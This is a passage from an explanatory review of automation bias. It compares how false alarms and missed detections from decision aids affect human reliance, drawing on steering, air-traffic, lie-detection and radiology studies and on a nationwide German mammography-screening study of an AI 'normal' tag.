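Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well the students steered before any failure or alarm occurred. A student who trusts the aid's silence can ignore the gauge and concentrate on the ball. Students with the miss-prone aid had good reason to keep checking the gauge, and they steered worse than students with the perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid had no such reason, because their aid never missed a failure, but they also steered worse than students with the perfect aid, even on trials where their own aid stayed silent throughout. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance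 and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. The average steering error was larger with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone one, but not significantly.

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses. The damage was mostly in slower responses and in reports of failures that had not happened. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid reported a failure on about 12 of 40 normal trials, compared with about seven for students with the miss-prone aid. The groups differed less in how many real failures they reported. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid reported 93%, or about 37 of 40. Students with the miss-prone aid reported all eight that it announced and 95% of the 32 that it missed, or about 38 of 40 in total. For the employee approving deletions, the equivalent would be slow answers and needless refusals more than lost archives.

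The 95% is far above the 59% of unannounced events that Skitka's students caught. Dixon's students knew that their aid missed most failures. When it was silent, the chance of a failure was still 44%, compared with 50% for someone with no aid, so its silence was almost no evidence of safety. Alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid were not much better as evidence of failure, since only 56% were true.

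### Why false alarms might reduce both kinds of trust

Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. The aid that raised false alarms spoke far more often than the others, and each announcement may have pulled attention away from the steering. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, which may stay hidden until the trial ends, so people may judge the whole aid unreliable without distinguishing between its errors. Finally, students may have looked at the gauge in advance so they could judge the next alarm quickly.

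Dixon and colleagues doubted this last explanation because the students' responses became slower, not faster. But the aid raised an alarm on 72 of the 80 trials, and someone who expects an alarm on nine trials out of ten has good reason to start reading the gauge early. If the students did this, they steered worse because they were preparing for alarms, not because they distrusted the aid when it was silent, and the effect should be smaller where alarms are rare.

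Later tests gave mixed results. Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use*, also found that false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* cites evidence that false alarms put people off an aid more than misses do even when both are equally noticeable, which would mean noticeability isn't the whole explanation. But its own attempt to reproduce the effect, in simulated baggage screening, found no general difference in speed or accuracy between the two kinds of error. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots who received more false alerts complied less, as Dixon's students did, but performed better on their other task.

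### Paying to check an explicit "no target"

The aids in Dixon's experiment signalled failures and otherwise gave no message. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) tested an aid that gave an explicit answer whether or not it detected a target, and directly measured whether people checked that answer. Seventy-two students saw a blurry picture of nine digits for one second and had to decide whether it contained a 3. The aid showed its answer as a coloured bar and a written message. Students won ten points for a correct decision and lost ten for a wrong one, and they could give up two points to see the picture again for three seconds.

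Participants checked the aid's "no target" answers more often than its "target" answers, even when both were right 80% of the time. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people readily accepted reassurance. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people are less willing to miss something than to raise a false alarm. The task may also have contributed, because participants could confirm a target as soon as they saw a 3 but had to read all nine digits to rule one out.

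Wiczorek and Meyer also varied the framing, telling half the students that they were screening for cancer and the other half that they were sorting two types of tissue. With an aid prone to false alarms, the cancer group checked much more than the sorting group, and checked often whichever answer the aid gave. That resembles Dixon's result, but the test of whether this pattern depended on the type of answer was not statistically significant.

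The students' caution may not carry over to more accurate labels. A wrong decision left a student 20 points worse off than a right one, so it was worth giving up two points for a second look that revealed the right answer whenever the aid's answer had more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The aids' "no target" answers were wrong 20% or 40% of the time. In the example of the firm with 10,000 deletion requests, a "routine" label is wrong about one time in 940. At that rate, someone scored the same way would do better on average to accept the label without looking.

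### Air traffic controllers and the "cry wolf" effect

The **"cry wolf" effect** is the tendency to ignore true alarms, or respond to them slowly, after many false ones. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for it among air traffic controllers, whose software alerts them when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. The researchers used records of 495 alerts to work out which were false and when, if at all, the controller changed an aircraft's course. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% at individual centres.

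Centres with more false alerts also had more unanswered alerts, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers there ignored more true alerts or took longer to respond. The team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers five facilities and reports that a higher rate of false alerts was not associated with more cases of aircraft getting too close. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

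The share of false alarms was almost the same for these controllers and Dixon's students (45% and 44%), so it can't explain why they behaved differently. A more likely reason is that watching aircraft is the controllers' main job. An alert often concerned a pair of aircraft they had already noticed, so they could judge it quickly. Dixon's students had to turn from the joystick and do mental arithmetic. Controllers also know that ignoring a true alert could contribute to a collision, whereas the students could lose only part of a bonus.

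The field data partly support this explanation. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied on the system more but complied with it less, which suggests that their own view of the traffic protected them in the easier cases. An employee who sees only the name "archive_old" is in a position more like the students' than like that of a controller who can see the traffic on screen.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a US Federal Aviation Administration report, found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. Since an unanswered alert is not always a sign of neglect, anyone looking for a cry wolf effect has to separate true alerts from false ones, as Wickens and colleagues did.

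However, even at the best centre in their study, 28% of alerts were false. If that rate was enough to dull controllers' responses everywhere, a comparison between centres would not show it. Their result also does not apply to much higher rates. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) warns that controllers might come to disregard alerts if false ones are frequent and sound the same as other alarms. In the deletion example, about 85% of the labeller's alarms are false, well above the highest rate in the study.

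### A wrong "positive" and a wrong "negative"

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) compared false reassurance with false alarms more directly. Participants imagined they were clinicians and sorted pictures of tissue samples into "positive" and "negative" for an invented disease, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI recommendation appeared above each of the first 60 samples, but not the last 25. Ten of the 60 recommendations were wrong, always on samples with the same 60:40 mix of cells. The wrong recommendation was always "positive" for some participants and always "negative" for others.

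The first experiment, with 175 university students, compared ways of describing the AI's accuracy. Students who were told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the samples on which it erred. Those told that 80% of its recommendations were correct misclassified 20%, and those told nothing misclassified 29%. Unexpectedly, students also made more errors when the AI's mistake was a false "positive", so Vicente and Matute examined this in two more experiments.

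In the second experiment, half of the 198 online participants read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. Without the warning, people misclassified 35% of the samples that the AI wrongly called "positive" and 24% of those it wrongly called "negative". With the warning, the rates were 15% and 19%. The warning had a significant effect, but the type of error did not (p = 0.27). In the third experiment, with 243 people, errors were again slightly more common after a false "positive", but the difference was still not significant (p = 0.06).

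These results give no sign that people accept reassurance more readily than alarms. In all three experiments, participants tended to accept alarms more readily, like the people in Skitka's reactor story who followed whichever source called for action. But the experiments could have missed a small difference, so they don't show that the two errors are equally harmful. Vicente and Matute point out that their participants were not medical experts and may not have seen a missed disease as worse than a false diagnosis. The difference might be larger in a real clinic, because doctors do see a missed disease as worse.

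In the third experiment, people who worked without the AI misclassified 4% of the samples on which the AI erred. People who used the AI misclassified 35% of those samples if they had read no warning and 32% if they had read one.

These are average error rates on samples that people could see in full beside the label, so the AI's wrong answers led many of them to make mistakes they would not have made alone. The warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. It may have helped afterwards, when everyone worked alone. People who had used the AI without a warning still made significantly more errors than those who had never used it, while people who had read the warning did not. No group had an aid that sometimes gave no answer, so the experiments can't show whether a wrong "negative" does more harm than a missing alert.

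### Verdicts of lying and of truthfulness

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite tendency in lie detection. In the study, 373 people each judged ten written statements about matters such as car accidents and missed deadlines. Each statement appeared beside a fictitious AI's verdict, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). The AI was 89% accurate for some participants and 54% for others, and the researchers told them which. Participants then gave their own verdict on the same scale.

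When the AI called a statement a lie, people's verdicts were on average 19 points closer to the "true" end than the AI's, but when it called a statement true, their verdicts were only five points closer to the "lie" end. The gap between people's verdicts and the AI's was widest when the AI was very confident. With the more accurate AI, people moved 26 points away from very confident verdicts of lying and 15 points away from very confident verdicts of truthfulness.

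The word "reject" in the paper's title is too strong for the average response. Very confident verdicts were 40 to 50 points from the middle of the scale. After a very confident accusation from the more accurate AI, people ended up at about −19 on average, still on the "lie" side. After an accusation that the AI was barely sure of, they ended up at about +3. People followed confident accusations further, but not as far as the AI went. Some of the pattern also comes from the scale, because a person has much more room to move away from a verdict near the end than from one near the middle.

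People ended up further from the middle after a very confident verdict of truthfulness (about +30) than after an accusation from the same AI (−19), and this difference is harder to explain away. Loconte and colleagues link it to truth-default theory, which holds that people assume honesty unless something makes them suspicious, and to the social cost of calling someone a liar. People's changes to the AI's verdicts also made them less accurate. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people using the more accurate AI scored 0.76, while the AI alone scored 0.90.

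The results of this study and the tissue experiments may differ because people try hardest to avoid the error they would least like to be responsible for. In the tissue task that might be missing a disease, and in the lie-detection task it might be accusing an honest person. If so, an employee whose colleagues complain about every refused deletion would too easily accept an explanation that calls a deletion "routine", while one who expects to be blamed for lost files would give more weight to an explanation that calls it "dangerous". But the studies differ in many other ways, and none of them tested this idea.

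### Trust learned over many trials

Most of these experiments measure the trust people develop over dozens of trials with an aid that errs often. In Dixon's experiment, the screen also flashed green or red after every trial to show the students whether they had been right, so they quickly learned how far to trust the aid. Overseers at work rarely get such feedback.

The effect of a wrong label also depends on what came before it. In their first experiment, Vicente and Matute kept the AI's errors out of the first ten samples so that people would not start with a bad impression of it. In their third experiment, people using the AI made more mistakes on the last five of its ten wrong recommendations than on the first five. Their trust had apparently grown within a few minutes, even though the AI kept making the same error.

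An employee who has seen 900 correct "routine" labels has had far longer to develop that trust, and the next label may be the first wrong one. Loconte's participants judged only ten statements, but they knew the AI's accuracy from the start and were looking for lies. None of these experiments measured how people respond to a single confident error after a long run of correct labels, and we can infer little about their response to the first miss from an average over 32.

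## Radiologists shown a wrong AI result

Most participants in those experiments were students or online volunteers doing an unfamiliar task. Radiologists read images for a living, and a biopsy or later scan can often show whether they were right. Researchers can also compare readings of the same image with and without a computer's result, which gives a baseline for each kind of error.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

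Computer-aided detection (CAD) software came before today's AI for reading mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. It puts marks, called prompts, on features that might indicate cancer, so that readers are less likely to overlook them. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 film readers the mammograms of 60 women along with the CAD output, and asked them to decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the researchers chose the films so that the output was wrong for half of those cancers. After some unexpected results, the team had 19 other readers judge the same films without the computer.

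When computer-aided detection (CAD) software missed a cancer, 21% of readers using it recognised the cancer, compared with 46% of readers without it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) cite this result in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* as a precedent for their own work.

The readers knew that the software had examined the film and would mark anything suspicious, so the absence of a prompt implied that it had found nothing worth a second look, even though they received no message that the film was normal. This silent miss more than halved the catch rate. *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) explains that in some cases the software missed the cancer but put prompts elsewhere on the mammogram. Those prompts could also have drawn the reader's eye to the wrong place.

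The readers weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the group with CAD may have been weaker. But that wouldn't easily explain why the gap was widest on the cancers the software got wrong, because weaker readers should have missed more cancers of every kind. The 46% also shows that these cancers were hard to see even without CAD.

The team did this work to supplement a larger UK trial, in which CAD did not change how many cancers readers found overall. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, a later analysis of that trial found both gains and losses, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case. The average effect can therefore be close to zero even when readers find substantially fewer of the cancers that the software misses.

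### An explicit "Normal"

Bernstein and colleagues used a written verdict instead of prompts and tested both kinds of error. Six radiologists with one to 14 years' experience read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session used no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the experimenter read it aloud.

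The radiologists believed they were evaluating several AI programs, but a researcher had chosen every result. Twelve of the 90 results were wrong. Four X-rays that showed cancer were labeled "Normal", and eight that showed no cancer were labeled "Abnormal". One radiologist doubted the cover story, so the analysis includes only the other five.

In some AI sessions, the experimenters said that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in others that they would delete it. In the last session, a box outlined the suspicious area on every X-ray labelled "Abnormal".

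| Radiologists' errors when the AI was wrong | No AI | Result kept | Result deleted | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers (4 X-rays labelled "Normal") | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Unneeded follow-up (8 X-rays labelled "Abnormal") | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

False reassurance and false alarms from the AI both led radiologists to make errors they would not have made alone. Which did more harm depends on whether we measure the rise in errors in percentage points or as a ratio. When the AI result was kept in the file and no box was shown, the rate of missed cancers rose by 30 percentage points and the rate of unneeded follow-up by 35, so false alarms look slightly worse. But missed cancers became 12 times as common, while unneeded follow-up became only 1.7 times as common.

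That second comparison exaggerates the difference because the radiologists were already sending 51% of these healthy patients for a scan, and that rate can't double. One alternative is to compare the shares of correct readings that the AI made wrong. This share was about 31% for the wrong "Normal" and about 71% for the wrong "Abnormal".

The measures disagree because the two sets of X-rays were not equally difficult. Bernstein and colleagues write that they put the AI's errors on cases radiologists were likely to get right. That was true of the four cancers, which almost nobody missed unaided, but evidently not of the eight healthy patients. The experiment therefore compares false reassurance about obvious tumours with false alarms about ambiguous X-rays.

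### How much four cancers can show

Five radiologists reading four X-rays each make only 20 readings per session. The percentages come from a statistical model, but they correspond to about one missed cancer at most without AI and six or seven with it. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006), but its size is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0.4% to 16% without AI, and from 22% to 47% with a kept result and no box. For unneeded follow-up without AI, it runs from 19% to 82%. These ranges are too wide for the difference between a rise of 30 points and a rise of 35 to show which error is worse.

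The evidence on false reassurance also comes from just four X-rays. If one tumour looked like a harmless shadow once someone had called the X-ray normal, that image alone could account for much of the rise. Adding more radiologists wouldn't solve this problem, since they would all be reading the same four images.

The session without AI always came first, so the radiologists might have grown careless by the later ones. Carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause, because they became more accurate in those sessions on the X-rays that the AI labelled correctly.

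The study is good evidence that an explicit, wrong "Normal" from an AI can make radiologists miss cancers they would otherwise have caught. It puts their catch rate for these cancers at about 97% without AI (d0 in the break-even formula) and 67% after a wrong "Normal" (dR). It can't show whether no verdict would have been better, because the AI gave one on every image.

A comparison with the CAD study doesn't settle that either. Readers missed more than half of the cancers they would otherwise have caught when the CAD software didn't flag them, and less than a third when they were shown the word "Normal". But the CAD readers were looking for much fainter cancers, and it is harder to see that a result is wrong when the tumour is faint.

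*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) came closer to a direct test. The software put a message beside the mammogram instead of marking the image. In some conditions, a message appeared only when the software suspected cancer. In others, every mammogram had a message stating whether cancer was present or absent. The study also varied how certain the message sounded. People still relied too much on the software, but they missed fewer cancers when the message was definitive and appeared only when the software suspected cancer.

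This suggests that silence is safer than an explicit all-clear. The evidence is indirect, though, because a more definitive warning could also reduce misses by getting people to act on the cancers the software finds.

### Keeping the result on file, and drawing a box

Radiologists in Bernstein's study were less willing to contradict an AI result that would stay in the patient's file. They recommended unneeded follow-up for 86.0% of the healthy patients when the wrong "Abnormal" result would stay in the file and 80.5% when the experimenters were going to delete it (p = 0.03). They missed 33.0% of cancers when the wrong result would stay and 26.7% when it would be deleted. This difference is slightly larger in percentage points but was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), probably because it is based on half as many X-rays.

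Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with a recorded result seems safer to a radiologist who might have to defend the decision later. Their participants faced no lawsuits or injured patients, so the effect could be larger in a hospital. A similar pressure could affect the employee approving deletions if the firm's log records every time someone overrode the labeller.

The box also reduced missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04), even though none of the four cancers labelled "Normal" had a box. Bernstein and colleagues think that boxes on the other images saved the radiologists effort, so they could search the images labelled "Normal" more carefully. If so, a labeller that shows overseers where a flagged problem is might also help them catch the problems it misses.

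Practice is another possible explanation, because the box session always came last, after the radiologists had read the same 90 X-rays three times. Unneeded follow-up fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, but the reduction was not significant.

### Errors that real software made

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used a commercial program's actual errors, which avoided the risk of inventing errors that no real program might make. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with the program's prompts. An eye tracker recorded their gaze in both rounds. The program had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

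The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They did better on its false alarms, correctly clearing 39% of those healthy cases with the AI, up from 21% without it.

The second result is the opposite of Bernstein's, and the design of the prompts may explain it. The program scored each suspicious region from 0 to 100 and displayed those that scored 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy mammogram with three prompts, two that scored 35 and one that scored 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it working alone, but only two did with the AI. Readers may have taken a score of 10 or 35 to mean that the region was probably harmless, in which case some of the program's "false alarms" were closer to mild reassurance.

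The readers may also have become less willing to recall women in general in the second round. That would lower the share of cancers caught and raise the share of healthy women cleared, and both happened. Because the round with AI always came second, the design can't separate this general change from a response to particular prompts.

The eye-tracking data bear on whether readers stopped looking or looked and discounted what they saw. When the program had missed a cancer, the readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Taib and colleagues, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), interpret this as reduced search effort. But this rate fell by only about 6%, while the catch rate fell by almost half. Some readers may well have looked at the tumour and decided it was not worth a recall because the program had not marked it, but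 a rate averaged over the whole image can't show whether anyone looked at the tumour.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study of six breast radiologists that provides stronger evidence of discounting. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category. In some cases, the radiologists saw the advice only after reaching their own conclusion. In 61 of 180 such readings with wrong advice, they abandoned a correct first reading for the AI's answer. They had already examined the image, so a failure to look can't explain the change.

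### Does experience protect radiologists?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A purported AI suggested a category for each. It was right on the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the other 40.

When the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% in the inexperienced group, 25% in the moderately experienced group and 46% in the very experienced group. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the groups' average experience with mammograms as five months, 13 months and nearly 11 years.

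Nobody read the mammograms without the AI, so these falls in accuracy don't show how much harm it caused. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, accuracy would have been lower on them anyway. A wrong category also doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. For example, the two most suspicious categories both normally lead to a biopsy.

The accuracy figures also don't separate suggestions that were too low, which resemble false reassurance, from those that were too high, which resemble false alarms. Dratsch and colleagues report bias separately for suggestions that were too high. This bias averaged 4.0 among inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 among moderately experienced ones and 1.2 among very experienced ones. Their abstract gives no such figures for suggestions that were too low, so the clearest evidence that experience helped is for false alarms.

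*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan both with and without a commercial AI program. On ten of the scans, the program had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm.

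Without AI, the three inexperienced readers were certain that the harmless feature was not an aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings. When they saw the false alarm, they were certain in only seven, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from nine to 21. The three moderately experienced readers were certain in 18 ratings without AI and 14 with the false alarm, which was not a significant change. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings with or without the false alarm.

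The inexperienced readers had some reason to follow the program, since they found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with its help. In Dratsch's study, inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two.

Two findings from Kim and colleagues suggest that aneurysms missed by the program could be a problem, though the study did not test such cases. Readers at every level worked faster with the AI, averaging 136 seconds per scan instead of 179. Many assumed that the manufacturer had designed the program to miss very little, and they worried little about what it might miss. The very experienced readers took 23% less time with the AI, so spending longer on each scan does not explain their resistance to false alarms.

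Taib's readers were experienced too, and their cancer detections fell by almost half when the program missed a cancer. Experience may help more with false alarms, as training may have done in the student flight experiment, because a prompt shows people where to check. An expert can then recognise a harmless loop in a vessel at a glance.

The evidence is mixed, however. The qualified radiologists in Bernstein's study often accepted false alarms. In Pesapane's study, the most experienced readers followed wrong advice in 30% of the cases where it came first, compared with 42% for the least experienced, but each group had only two readers.

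The aneurysm study could also exaggerate the benefit of experience, because two senior neuroradiologists defined the correct answers almost entirely from the same scans that the participants read. Very experienced participants might agree with them partly because they have the same habits.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students classify 50 knee X-rays with AI help, then scored the answers against two sets of expert labels. A radiologist panel found 23 of the X-rays too ambiguous to classify. The students seemed to rely too much on either the AI's positive results or its negative ones, depending on how the researchers treated those 23. The labels in Bernstein's study are more reliable, because biopsies had confirmed the cancers and CT scans had ruled out tumours in the healthy patients.

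### Do staged errors exaggerate the effect?

The AI in these experiments was wrong more often than any a clinic would use. In Dratsch's main set, 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong. Taib and Kim used real software but chose cases so that it was wrong on about half of them. Cancer was also far more common in the mammogram and X-ray studies than in ordinary screening. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that Dratsch's experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but that it does not estimate the size of the effect in routine screening.

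A high error rate affects how often radiologists see a wrong result, but not necessarily how they respond to each one. The catch rates in the break-even formula measure only that response. If radiologists notice frequent errors, they would probably trust the AI less, and the experiments would then understate the effect of an AI that is nearly always right. The high share of cancers in the experiments could also make them understate this effect, since people tend to miss more cases when the disease is rare.

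The choice of errors is a more serious problem. Radiologists working alone spotted the tumours 97% of the time, and a competent program would seldom call such obvious tumours normal. Bernstein and colleagues argue that using these cases makes their result conservative, because people are harder to mislead about an image they find clear. But a catch rate of 97% can also fall further than one of 46%, so using obvious tumours could have raised or lowered the measured effect.

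Taib's study best answers this objection, because the program made the 14 misses itself. The catch rate fell by 32 points, close to the 30 in Bernstein's study. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* adds evidence from an AI with a lower error rate, which was wrong on 12% of cases. Readers followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and 76% of those where it raised a false alarm. Both figures include errors that the readers would have made anyway.

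AI support can have a net benefit even if radiologists do much worse on the cancers it misses. Sánchez cites a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women in which screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading.

Some of the harm may come from wrong advice in general, whether a machine or a person gives it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave the second opinion on mammograms that either an AI or a colleague had read first. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that they reached the right decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. A firm that replaced its labeller with a colleague's informal approval might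 therefore do no better.

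## AI that marks scans as normal in daily practice

Most of those reading experiments used cases chosen so that the AI would often be wrong. In routine breast screening, software is seldom wrong about the scans it rates as clearly normal, so explicitly labelling them as normal might do more good than harm. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied such a label at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Their study, PRAIM, included 461,818 women, whose scans were read by 119 radiologists.

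### The normal tag and the safety net

In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist, and they recall the woman for further tests if the suspicion remains.

The software in PRAIM comes from Vara, a Berlin company whose staff co-wrote the study. It tags the least suspicious scans, about 57%, as "normal" in the radiologist's list of scans to read. On the most suspicious 1.5%, it shows nothing at first. If the radiologist judges such a scan unsuspicious, the software displays an alert, called the safety net, that marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. The remaining 42% or so get neither a tag nor an alert.

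When the AI tags a cancer as "normal", it gives false reassurance. The safety net offers little protection against this error, because to trigger it the AI would have to rate the same scan as both highly unsuspicious and highly suspicious.

Radiologists can see the tag before they open the images, but they see the safety net only after reaching their own conclusion, which Eisemann and colleagues argue limits automation bias.

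Among women whose scans were read with the AI, the safety net appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of those cases. These changes led to 541 recalls, of which 204 resulted in cancer diagnoses and 337 were of women without cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers, though the second reader might have flagged some of them anyway.

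### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

The software assessed every scan, but radiologists chose for each scan whether to report in Vara's viewer or their usual one. A scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer.

Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the list before they chose a viewer, and it influenced their choice. Some read the tagged scans in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, because it could enlarge all four images at once and because sharing annotations was easier when colleagues used the same viewer. As a result, the AI group contained more scans that were almost certainly healthy, which made its raw detection rate look worse than it should.

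| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Scans that the AI rated normal | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 scans rated normal | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 other scans | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

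To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated how likely each scan was to end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI rated it normal. They gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group, and little to those that radiologists nearly always or nearly never read with the AI. After this adjustment, called overlap weighting, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with the AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

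The adjustment widened the gap from 0.4 to 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women, so the main result depends heavily on it. When the team repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, the difference almost vanished, as it should. But the adjustment only distinguished scans rated normal from all others. Among those others, the AI rated 3.7% highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group, so the AI group may still have had slightly more cancers to find.

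The control group is also an imperfect no-label baseline, because a radiologist who noticed that a scan had no tag and then switched viewers already knew the AI had not cleared it.

### Twenty cancers behind a "normal" tag

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged "normal". Radiologists in the control group found 25 among the 107,164 scans that the AI rated normal. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found 36, so the tag may have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers. This estimate is uncertain because the counts are small and unadjusted, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty.

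Radiologists sent 5.2% of tagged scans in the AI group to a consensus discussion and recalled 1.2%, compared with 5.1% and 1.1% of the equivalent scans in the control group. If the tag had made radiologists less suspicious in general, both rates should have been lower with the AI, so these figures don't suggest that they were approving tagged scans without checking them carefully.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading scans that the software tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds for scans with neither a tag nor an alert and 99 seconds for those with an alert. But scans that software classifies as clearly normal are probably quicker to read even without a tag. Eisemann and colleagues could not time the control group, so we don't know how much of the time saved was due to the tag.

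Even if the tag did hide 16 cancers, the 204 found through the safety net far outnumber them. The AI had also rated as normal only 45 (1.6%) of the 2,881 scans with cancers that radiologists found in both groups. That rate would be far below the break-even miss rate in the earlier deletion example.

A wrong "normal" label can cause a missed cancer only if the reader would otherwise have found it, and the cancers that real software rates normal seem to be hard for people to spot too, unlike the obvious tumours in Bernstein's experiment. If the control group's rate is a fair baseline, the tag could have caused at most about 36 missed cancers, even if nobody had looked at any of the tagged scans. Eisemann and colleagues modelled a policy of clearing every tagged scan automatically, and found that detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls were 15% lower.

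The study can't show whether the tag itself improved detection, because it compared using both the tag and the safety net with using neither. The 204 safety-net cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, which is most of the estimated gain. The safety net alone might have found as many cancers or more, unless the time saved on tagged scans helped radiologists read the others better.

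The health benefit may also be smaller than the increase in detection. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that in some women would never become dangerous. The detection rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance.

### When targets are rare

A tag can affect radiologists even if they give no weight to the AI's rating, because it changes how often they see cancer. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in about one in 160 women overall, but in only one in 5,800 of the scans that the AI rated normal. Vara's viewer had a separate tab that showed the tagged scans one after another.

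People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the **low-prevalence effect**, and Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with visual searches. When they reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

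The two explanations closely match the earlier distinction between not looking and looking but discounting. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes people who give up sooner and inspect less of the image when targets are rare, so they never look at many of the targets they miss. People also become less willing to call something ambiguous a target, which should reduce both false alarms and catches.

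Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, which brought the share of cases with cancer to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital.

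Besides the difference in prevalence, radiologists in the laboratory session knew they were in a study and that no patient would suffer from a false alarm, which may have made them more willing to report a cancer. Evans and colleagues point out that a test that changes only prevalence is impossible, because radiologists would notice if half their screening patients had cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as difficult to reduce.

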